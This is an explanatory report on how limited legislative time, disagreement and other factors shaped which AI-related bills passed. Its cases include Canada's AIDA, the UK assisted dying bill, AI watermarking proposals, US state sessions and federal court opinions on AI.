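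In the US, bills survive the break between a Congress's two yearly sessions but not the end of the Congress. If the House does not pass the DEFIANCE Act before 3 January 2027, the Senate's January 2026 vote will no longer count and senators will have to pass the bill a third time.

The European Parliament loses much less unfinished legislation at an election. Any position it has already adopted in plenary remains valid, and committees can ask to resume work on the rest. The proposed AI Liability Directive carried over after the 2024 election and failed only because the Commission withdrew it.

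### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act on 16 June 2022, as the third part of Bill C-27. The first two parts would have replaced the privacy law for businesses and set up a tribunal to hear appeals against privacy penalties. The AI part would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, but it left ministers to define that term later by regulation.

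The bill took 312 days to pass second reading, in April 2023. The Speaker let MPs vote on the AI part separately, but both parts then went to the same committee. The committee began hearings that September and started going through the clauses in spring 2024. Members began with privacy, got stuck on questions such as the tribunal, and never reached the AI part. On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister, and parliament was prorogued. By then the bill was 935 days old and had spent 623 days in committee.

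Lack of time clearly contributed to the bill's failure. The AI part came after a long and contentious privacy law, so a dispute about a tribunal could delay the rules on AI. From late September 2024, the opposition also blocked most business in the House in a dispute over government documents. Committees could still meet, but the bill would have been hard to pass even if the committee had finished its work.

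Objections to the bill's content also caused delay. The government had held no public consultation on the AI part before introducing it, and most of its later meetings were with businesses. Critics objected that the text left too much to regulations and that the official enforcing the law would work under the minister responsible for promoting the AI industry. In autumn 2023 the minister offered extensive amendments, including a list of the systems that would count as high-impact, so witnesses spent part of the hearings discussing a text that was about to change. If the government had consulted first, it might have needed fewer of those 623 days.

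The EU's AI Act shows that a law like this can take more than 935 days. Under the same limit, the Commission's proposal of April 2021 would have expired on 12 November 2023, 27 days before negotiators reached their deal.

The end of the session killed C-27, but nobody revived it because policy had changed. The best evidence that the bill's content mattered comes from after the prorogation. Ministers could have asked the House to reinstate the bill when it returned, but the new prime minister, Mark Carney, called an election first. His party won, so the government could have introduced the AI part again. Instead, Evan Solomon, the new AI minister, said it would not return in its old form, and the government later chose narrower bills on election deepfakes and chatbots.

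### The assisted dying bill

The clearest recent case of a contested private member's bill running out of time concerns assisted dying rather than AI. Kim Leadbeater, a Labour MP, came first in the 2024 ballot and introduced a bill to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales get help to end their lives. MPs gave it a second reading by 330 votes to 275 and passed it in June 2025 by 314 to 291, after more than 100 hours of debate.

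In the Lords, peers tabled more than 1,200 amendments to a bill of 51 pages. Matthew England, a researcher speaking on a Hansard Society podcast, put that at about 23 per page. No other bill of its size or larger that session had more than six. The government was neutral on the bill and gave it no government time, but its chief whip arranged extra Fridays. That brought the total to sixteen, with two for second reading and fourteen for committee. By the end of the last one, on 24 April 2026, peers had completed seven of the 59 clauses. At that pace the remaining 52 would have needed about 97 more Fridays, though later clauses usually go faster. The bill fell without a final vote in the Lords.

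Lord Falconer, the bill's sponsor in the Lords, said it had failed "not because of a lack of time" but because a small minority would not cooperate. Parallel Parliament's *All 3 Parliamentary debates on 24th Apr 2026* (2026) reproduces his comparison with the Crime and Policing Bill, which had 429 pages and took 15 committee sittings. Page count is only a rough measure of how much scrutiny a bill needs, and a mistake in this one could have led to someone's death. Baroness Campbell, who opposed the bill, said of her amendments, "That is not obstruction; it is our duty." Baroness Coffey, who tabled 111 amendments, said she had needed many of them because departments refused to release their discussions with the sponsors. Two Lords committees had also criticised how much the bill left to ministers.

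The bill would have run out of time even if both sides were sincere. The Lords cannot select amendments or impose a timetable, so the bill's sponsor needed opponents to agree to a schedule. He tried several times to get their agreement and failed. In Cox's imaginary legislature, too, giving a bill priority is of little use if everyone can still delay it. England (2025), in *The assisted dying bill*, noted that peers debated seven amendments at the first committee sitting and had tabled 101 new ones within a week. Extra Fridays could not solve the problem because peers were tabling amendments faster than they could debate them.

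In the next session, Lauren Edwards, another Labour MP, came second in the new ballot and brought back the text that the Commons had passed. On 11 September 2026 MPs rejected it at second reading by 286 votes to 270, according to Evangelicals Now's *MPs vote against assisted suicide bill*.

Compared with the vote of June 2025, the yes side had lost 44 votes and the no side five. The bill failed mainly because supporters stayed away or changed sides. Some may have been persuaded by the Lords debates, and others may have disliked being asked to approve an old text unchanged. In April, Falconer had said that a majority of the Commons still supported the bill. Without the second vote, people could have gone on believing that it had failed only because it ran out of time.

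### Did it crowd out other bills?

Sixteen Fridays for one bill still left some time for other private members' bills. England warned that extra Fridays would reduce that time. The chief whip's timetable, in Parallel Parliament (2025), shared one of the new dates between the bill and the others.

Seven other private members' bills had passed the Commons and were in the Lords alongside the assisted dying bill around the end of October 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's list *Private Members' Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament*. All seven still became law, four of them between January and March 2026, while the assisted dying committee was still sitting. Peers had dispensed with committee stage for two of the seven by the time of the list, so those two needed very little Friday time.

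Eight private members' bills became law in the whole session. The median was also eight across the eleven earlier sessions in which members introduced such bills, according to Hansard Society figures. The session was unusually long, which should have helped, but two of the three earlier long sessions produced only seven each.

The assisted dying bill more plausibly displaced other bills in the Commons, where it used four Fridays, three of them for report stage and third reading. Two other bills, on drug classification and remote court hearings, were still at report stage that autumn and never became law. They may have lost time to the assisted dying bill, though other obstacles could also have stopped them. In the Lords, peers probably lost some chances to debate their own bills, but those bills seldom become law anyway.

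No AI bill clearly lost its chance to pass because of the extra Fridays given to the assisted dying bill. Baroness Owen's deepfake bill and Lord Clement-Jones's bill on public sector algorithms finished in the Lords in February 2025, seven months before the assisted dying bill took its first Friday there. The autumn list shows no Commons stage for either. By September, Lord Holmes's AI bill had already waited six months for a second reading. The extra Fridays may have lengthened that wait, but a debate in the Lords would not have given him the government's support.

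### Forty-three proposals on AI watermarking

Proposals on labelling AI-generated material also usually expire. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 bills and laws on watermarks, which are visible or hidden marks in such material, and on other ways to identify it. Only seven became law. Most of the other 36 failed because a legislative period ended, though Louisiana's governor vetoed one.

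| Where | Proposals | Became law |
|---|---|---|
| US states (18 of them) | 32 | 6 |
| US Congress | 10 | 0 |
| EU | 1 | 1 |

The researchers searched three American trackers of AI and deepfake legislation, plus the EU's official databases, for words such as "watermark", "provenance" and "deepfakes". They kept documents published between 1 January 2022 and 3 January 2025, the day the 118th Congress ended. The search found 50 documents, of which they discarded one as irrelevant and set aside six that were guidance or orders rather than legislation.

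That method suits the study's purpose of comparing how legislators define these technologies, but it is a much weaker test of why bills fail. The sample window closed with the Congress, so every federal bill in it had either become law or expired by the last day. The trackers are also selective, and one covers only election deepfakes. The 16 percent success rate is therefore weak evidence about AI bills in general. The single EU entry is even weaker evidence, since the AI Act covers far more than watermarks.

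The study calls the 36 failures "rejected", but most were never voted down. Bills expire by default, so expiry alone doesn't show why a bill failed. A chair may have ignored a bill because most members disliked it, or a popular bill may have needed one more week. Sponsors also have a reason to blame the calendar. David Beamish, a former senior Lords official, said on another Hansard Society podcast that peers typically give bills that start in their house a second reading whatever they think of them. Such a bill can therefore seem halfway to becoming law when it has hardly any support.

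Reintroduction is a better test of whether a bill failed only for lack of time. The TAKE IT DOWN Act expired at the end of one Congress and became law within five months of the next, so it had real support. The assisted dying bill was reintroduced and lost. A researcher could follow the 36 watermarking proposals in the same way, checking which ones their sponsors reintroduced, whether the text changed and whether they then received a vote. If a sponsor never reintroduced a bill, it probably had problems besides a lack of time.

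### Signs that a bill is about to expire

The simplest check is to divide the remaining work by the pace so far. England applied this check to the assisted dying bill in November 2025, when it had more than 1,000 amendments and four planned committee sittings. He expected over 90 groups of amendments, and peers had debated two on the first day. At that rate, the committee needed about 45 sittings. The shortfall was visible five months before the bill fell.

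Other signs are easy to find in the public record:

- The list of amendments is growing faster than members are debating it.
- The next stage has no date, or a date that puts the bill well down a Friday's list.
- A bill that needs public money has passed second reading, but ministers have not moved the money resolution.
- The committee has turned to other business without finishing the bill.
- In Congress, the two chambers still have different texts and only a few sitting weeks remain.

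The Lords also recommends minimum gaps between stages, which add up to about six weeks for a long bill. Peers can agree to waive the gaps, but if anyone objects, a long bill that arrives from the Commons a month before prorogation has no realistic chance of passing. The exact end of a Westminster session is often uncertain until quite late, so a sponsor should plan for the session to end early.

### What a sponsor can still do

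While the session lasts, a sponsor can ask for more time or make the bill need less. England lists several sources of extra time in the Lords: more Fridays, spare time on other weekdays, earlier starts and government time. Ministers who want to stay neutral can let the house vote on the matter. Removing the most disputed clauses may work better, because a short bill with no amendments can skip committee in the Lords. Even helpful changes in the second house carry a risk, because they send the bill back to the first house, where it needs time again. The sponsor can also try to add the text to a suitable government bill that is already moving.

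Once a bill expires, its sponsor has to find a new slot. *The assisted dying bill* (England and Fox, 2026) sets out three routes for a British bill: a high place in the next ballot, a presentation bill, or a government bill on which MPs have a free vote. The third is the quickest, but only ministers can choose it.

A bill that passed the Commons and then ran out of time in the Lords can still become law under the Parliament Acts if MPs pass it again in the next session. The Commons must have sent it to the Lords at least a month before the end of each session, and at least a year must pass between its Commons second reading in the first session and its Commons third reading in the second. Parliament has used this procedure seven times since 1911, never for a private member's bill. A backbencher would also need ministers to provide time for the bill.

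The text must be virtually identical both times, which makes the procedure awkward for AI because a definition of a companion chatbot, for example, could be out of date before the year is over. MPs can suggest amendments alongside the old text, but these take effect only if the Lords accepts them. Owen and Holmes could not have used the procedure because their bills started in the Lords.

In Congress, sponsors can reintroduce a bill in the first days of the new term, which gives them nearly two years before it expires again. They should first find out what stopped it. If the two chambers had almost agreed, the old text may be the best place to start. If a committee chair never intended to hold a hearing, the same text probably won't get one this time either, unless the committee has a new chair, as many will in January 2027.

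## Testing whether time decided the order in which AI harms were legislated

Scarce time held up many AI bills, but other causes could have produced the same delays. Choosing between these explanations requires a record of which harms legislators dealt with first, and then cases in which the explanations predict different results.

### The first law on each harm

The earliest national or EU legislation that meets two conditions counts as the first law on a harm. It must impose a duty or penalty on people or companies, which excludes instructions to ministers or the Pentagon. Its wording must also cover the AI version of the harm, either by naming AI, computer-made images or automated decisions, or by covering images regardless of how they were made. Laws are dated by their final approval because the dates they take effect often depend on later orders.

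"Partial" means the law covers only a small part of the harm. "None found" leaves open the possibility that a law exists, especially in Canada and New Zealand, where a relevant clause may be part of a larger act. Bill numbers mark Canadian government proposals, which may have passed since, so their status is worth checking.

| Harm | UK | Canada | New Zealand | US (federal) | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
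| AI-made child sexual abuse material | Nov 1994, government bill | June 1993, government bill | Aug 1993, government bill | Sept 1996, inside a spending bill | Dec 2003, Commission proposal |
| Sexual deepfakes of adults | Oct 2023, government bill | None found; C-16 proposed | None found; member's bill unfinished | May 2025, standalone bill | May 2024, Commission proposal |
| Automated decisions | July 1998, government bill | None found | None found | None found | Oct 1995, Commission proposal |
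| Chatbots used by children | Partial: Apr 2026, amendment to a government bill | None found; C-34 proposed | None found | None found | Partial: May 2024, AI Act |
| Creative work or likeness | None found | None found | None found | None found | Partial: Apr 2019, Commission proposal |
| Election deepfakes | None found | None found; C-25 proposed | None found | None found | Partial: May 2024, AI Act |
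| Frontier AI | None found; amendment pending | None found | None found | None found | May 2024, added to the AI Act during its passage |

The British law on chatbots requires them to protect users from illegal content, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026). The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit children's vulnerability and requires labels on deepfakes, including political ones. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets copyright owners opt out of having companies copy their published work for data mining.

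All five legislatures had a law covering AI-made child abuse images by the end of 2003, long before modern image generators existed, because legislators were already worried about computer-edited photographs. Three of the five have a law on sexual deepfakes of adults. European data protection law covered automated decisions early, but among these five only the UK followed, with a 1998 Act that implemented the EU's directive. Only the EU has a law on frontier AI.

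The order depends partly on which laws count. If only laws passed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 counted, sexual deepfakes would come first, in 2023, and child abuse material would drop to 2026, when Britain and the EU banned the AI tools that generate it. Frontier AI stays near the bottom either way.

The table has 35 cells but far fewer independent cases, because these legislatures borrow from each other. Harms were also not assigned to legislatures at random, so a harm legislated early may differ from one legislated late in its victims, its opponents and the length of the bill it needs, all at once.

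### What else could explain the order

If scarce time decided the order, short and uncontroversial bills would go first, popular bills would still have to wait for a slot, and legislation on a harm would advance once its sponsor found another bill to attach it to. Six other explanations lead to their own predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts that scarce time does not |
|---|---|
| Public outrage after a scandal | A harm moves up soon after a notorious case, though the legislature has no more hours than before |
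| Broad agreement | A divisive bill fails even when it has plenty of time |
| Fit with existing criminal law | Courts, which have no legislative timetable, also deal mainly with harms that existing law covers |
| Industry lobbying | Of two equally short bills, the one that costs companies more waits longer |
| Trade pressure | Governments outside the US hold back rules on American companies when trade relations are tense |
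| Uncertainty about the harm | Harms with known victims come before predicted ones, however short the bill |

Public outrage explains how quickly AI harms were legislated better than it explains their order. Britain and the EU had already acted against the sharing of sexual deepfakes before the Grok scandal of January 2026, and the US House did not vote on the DEFIANCE Act even after the scandal. The timeline in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) dates renewed scrutiny of companion chatbots to lawsuits in August 2025 over a teenager's suicide. California enacted its companion chatbot law 48 days later, but its legislators had been working on the bill since January.

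Lobbying probably affects what a law contains as well as when it passes. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* attributes the low success rate of state AI bills to continuing debate and industry pushback. Texas removed most of the obligations on private companies from a sweeping AI bill before passing it. But companies do not always win. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove certain content, and 14 states passed laws on companion or similar chatbots in the first half of 2026.

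The evidence on trade pressure is mixed. In February 2025 Britain joined the US in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris, which is consistent with reports that ministers delayed their AI bill to align with the US. Canada depends even more on American trade, yet its government proposed legal duties on chatbot companies, many of them American. Trade pressure also can't explain why Congress has no frontier AI law.

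Uncertainty could explain why frontier AI ranks low in the order, but it does not prevent legislation altogether. The EU, California and New York have all legislated on frontier models without waiting for a catastrophe.

Existing criminal law is the hardest of these explanations to separate from time. A bill that extends an old offence is usually short and popular, so we would expect it to pass early whether existing law, legislative time or popularity decided the order.

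### Popular bills that still waited

A bill with almost no opponents can still take a long time to pass. Laura McClure's deepfake bill in New Zealand waited over a year for its first reading, which was unanimous. A British measure with a much better slot was also slow. The government announced on 1 February 2025 that it would ban AI tools made for generating child abuse images. Hardly anyone in parliament would defend these tools, but the ban took 452 days to become law because it was part of a very large crime bill and had to wait for the rest.

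Even then the offence was not in force. The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) marks it as "prospective". Companies that need such tools to test their own models also need ministers' permission. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* explains that the Act lets ministers grant this permission, so some work remained after parliament had finished.

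One clear exception disproves the claim that agreement guarantees speed, so a few countries are enough to reject it. It is less clear that a shortage of parliamentary time caused the delays. New Zealand's justice minister spoke in favour of McClure's bill, and the government could have put the same two clauses into a bill of its own, so McClure was short of private members' time specifically.

### Harms that moved when a vehicle appeared

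The clearest sign that time matters would be a proposal that passes because a suitable bill has come along, while its content and supporters stay the same. Britain's 48-hour removal duty came close to this, becoming law 69 days after ministers announced it. Congress similarly put its first ban on computer-made child abuse images into a year-end spending bill in 1996. The Supreme Court struck down part of the ban in 2002, and Congress passed a narrower version the next year.

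In 2026, Nebraska passed a chatbot safety law as part of a bill on the privacy of farm data, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). All 49 members of the legislature voted for the bill, a week before the session ended. A separate chatbot bill might also have passed, but it would have had to get through its own debates in the time left.

Other proposals failed even though a bill was available to carry them. Ministers opposed Baroness Kidron's copyright disclosure rule, and the attempts to block state AI laws lacked support in the Senate. An available bill therefore seems to speed up a proposal that those in control are already willing to accept.

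That conclusion deserves moderate confidence. Successful amendments are easier to find than ones their sponsors dropped after a clerk called them irrelevant, so the known cases overstate how effective vehicles are. A vehicle can bring bargaining power as well as time, as it did for the EU's nudification ban. A fairer test would list every AI amendment offered to a set of suitable bills, including the failures, and compare the harms they addressed with harms for which no suitable bill appeared.

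### Time for other new subjects

Ministers who had no parliamentary time for a broad AI bill found time for other large or unexpected bills. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which regulates a kind of AI, has about a hundred sections and created a system for authorising self-driving cars and holding their makers responsible. The policy was ready because the Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law, had spent more than three years on it. In 2025, parliament met on a Saturday and passed an emergency steel industry bill through both houses in one day.

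New Zealand is a closer comparison. In May 2025 its government introduced a bill restricting pay equity claims and passed it the next day under urgency, a procedure that lets the House skip the usual waits. McClure lodged her deepfake bill five days after that vote.

The US Congress also found time for a new technology when its leaders wanted to. In 2025 it passed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, digital money whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar. The bill was contested, and the Senate spent several weeks on it. Unlike any frontier AI bill, it had the support of President Trump and much of the industry.

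These examples are good evidence that ministers and party leaders could have made time for more AI legislation. Because each bill still displaced something else, they had to rank their priorities, but the scarcity of time does not explain the order they chose. The Automated Vehicles Act suggests that having a finished policy matters a great deal, though one Act is not enough to show how much.

### Short sessions in the US states

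The 50 states offer many more cases than five national legislatures, and their session lengths vary widely. Ballotpedia's *Dates of 2025 state legislative sessions* lists a limit of 45 calendar days a year in Utah and 140 days every two years in Texas, while legislatures such as California's and Ohio's are full-time. If session time were the main constraint, states with short sessions should pass few AI laws.

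The table combines those limits with counts by Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute. A dash means the table has no comparable single-year count.

| Legislature | Regular sessions | AI laws, 2016–25 | Counts for 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 45 days a year | 24 | 9 in 2026 |
| Virginia | 30 days in odd years, 60 in even; the 2025 session took 46 | 25 | — |
| Wyoming | 40 days in odd years, about 20 in even | 1 | 1 or none in 2025 |
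| Maryland | 90 days a year | 28 | — |
| Texas | 140 days every two years | 17 | 12 in 2025; no session in 2026 |
| Rhode Island | No limit | 0 | None in 2025 |
| California | Full-time | 62 | 20 in 2025; none by 1 July 2026 |
| New York | Full-time | 18 | 10 in 2025 |
| Ohio | Full-time | 3 | 3 or fewer in 2025 |
| US Congress | Most of the year | 25 | 11 or fewer in 2025 |

Over the decade, Maryland passed more AI laws than Congress, Virginia passed the same number as Congress, and Utah passed one fewer. In 2025, Texas passed 12, while the national legislatures of the G20 countries passed 11 combined. Utah passed nine in 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Utah Governor Signs Nine AI Bills April 2026* (2026).

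The comparison with Congress is rough because Stanford HAI's state and national figures come from different datasets. The state figures include a law only if its final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", so they miss some deepfake laws, while the national figures count a huge defence act as one law. Comparing states with each other avoids mixing the two datasets. The National Conference of State Legislatures' *2025 Legislative Session Calendar* (2025) shows six states whose regular sessions that year lasted about two months or less. They averaged 11.5 AI laws over the decade, against 14.4 for the nine states that Ballotpedia marks as full-time. Without California, the full-time average falls to 8.5.

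A legislature can pass many bills in a short time. In 2026, Utah's passed 541 of 1,015 bills in 45 days, according to McKellar, Cabrera and colleagues (2026) in *2026 Utah Legislature ends with feelings of one long ‘Groundhog Day’*. That is almost twice as many as Congress passed in 2023 and 2024 combined.

In that session, two bills on sexual deepfakes and AI-made child abuse material passed, while a bill requiring AI developers to have safety plans did not. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (Cabrera, 2026) reported that the White House had sent a letter strongly opposing the safety-plan bill. The bill did not advance after that, according to FOX 13's *2026 Utah Legislature on energy and technology* (2026). All three bills had the same 45 days, so political pressure is a better explanation than the time limit.

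In Colorado and Virginia, legislators had time to address discrimination by AI but lacked agreement on it. Colorado's legislature passed a broad law in 2024 covering decisions such as hiring and housing. In August 2025, it held a six-day special session on the budget and AI, which gave legislators extra time to work on the law. They used it to postpone the law to mid-2026, and then cut back its scope before it took effect. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill within its 46-day session in 2025, but the governor vetoed it.

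Across the country, deepfake bills also became law more often than other AI bills. MultiState counted 301 deepfake bills in 2025, of which 68 (about 23 percent) became law. About 8 percent of other AI bills did, based on the total of 1,208 AI bills in MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. The two tallies differ slightly, but not by enough to affect the comparison. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) found that about 9 percent of the 210 bills it tracked on private AI companies became law. *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) reports that all of the dozens of "comprehensive" bills on algorithmic discrimination failed. Deepfake bills may have needed less debating time, so these figures alone can't rule out a shortage of time as the explanation, but the Colorado and Virginia cases make disagreement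 a more plausible one.

Time clearly matters when a legislature does not meet. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota had no regular session in 2026, and Brennen and colleagues predicted that this might slow state legislation. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July, 12 fewer than by that date in 2025. Texas's 12 laws from the year before could account for the entire drop, if the two trackers counted in similar ways. Brennen also suggests that federal threats against state AI laws discouraged some states. The number of states with a new law fell from 39 to 29, more than the four missing sessions can explain.

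Longer sessions may help most with complicated bills that have no earlier law to build on. California and New York passed the first state laws on frontier models, and Illinois's legislature has passed a third bill. All three legislatures are full-time. California and New York also wrote the first two laws on companion chatbots, in 2025. The next year 14 states followed, most of them building on those two texts, which takes far less time than writing a new one. But California, New York and Illinois are also large states under Democratic control, so staff size or party control could matter more than session length.

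States pass AI laws partly because Congress does not, and an NCSL official gave this as a main reason, PYMNTS reported. High output in the states therefore doesn't prove that Congress had the time. It does show, with fairly high confidence, that a legislature can pass many AI laws in a short session. The evidence that extra days make no difference is much weaker, because states with short sessions also differ from the others in size, party control and rules of debate.

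### The harms that courts hear

Federal courts provide a comparison because a judge does not need a majority leader's permission to hear a case. If courts also deal mainly with harms that fit existing law, then that fit can shape the order in which harms are addressed even without a shortage of floor time.

Yu and Hutson examined 559 US federal court opinions involving AI, from 2006 to April 2026, in *Visible to the Court* (2026). They used an AI model to sort most of the opinions and checked a sample by hand. In 217, the issue was the use of AI in the litigation itself, such as a document a chatbot had drafted badly. The other 342 give a better picture of harms outside the courtroom.

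| Subject of the dispute | Opinions | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 135 | 39% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 25% |
| Data protection | 43 | 13% |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 11% |
| Discrimination and equity | 22 | 6% |
| Unfair competition | 18 | 5% |

Yu and Hutson compared the court opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Discrimination and unequal performance made up about 15 percent of the incidents, more than twice their share of the opinions. The category closest to intellectual property made up 0.2 percent of incidents. Yu and Hutson conclude that court outcomes depend less on where AI causes harm than on which harms existing statutes recognise.

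Illinois's law on biometric data lets people sue over the collection of their facial measurements without proper consent, so lawyers have a ready claim against a company that uses facial recognition. A job applicant who blames hiring software for a rejection has a harder case to prove. Courts also usually require an actual injury, which rules out most lawsuits over harms that have not yet happened. A similar reason may explain why frontier AI is at the bottom of the legislative table.

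But the two orders differ considerably. Intellectual property comes first in court, while most of the five legislatures have no AI law protecting creative work. That makes sense, because people who can already sue under copyright law have less need of a new statute. The 135 opinions also overstate how often creators challenge AI companies. In 57, one owner of AI technology was suing another, often over a patent. Only 29 involved people affected by AI suing its owners.

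The comparison moderately supports the idea that existing law shapes which harms get attention. It can't show how much this affected any legislature, because lawsuits also depend on who can afford a lawyer and how much money they might win. Yu and Hutson searched for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" near the start of each opinion, so they would have missed cases that referred only to an algorithm. Those cases may well include many of the disputes over automated decisions.
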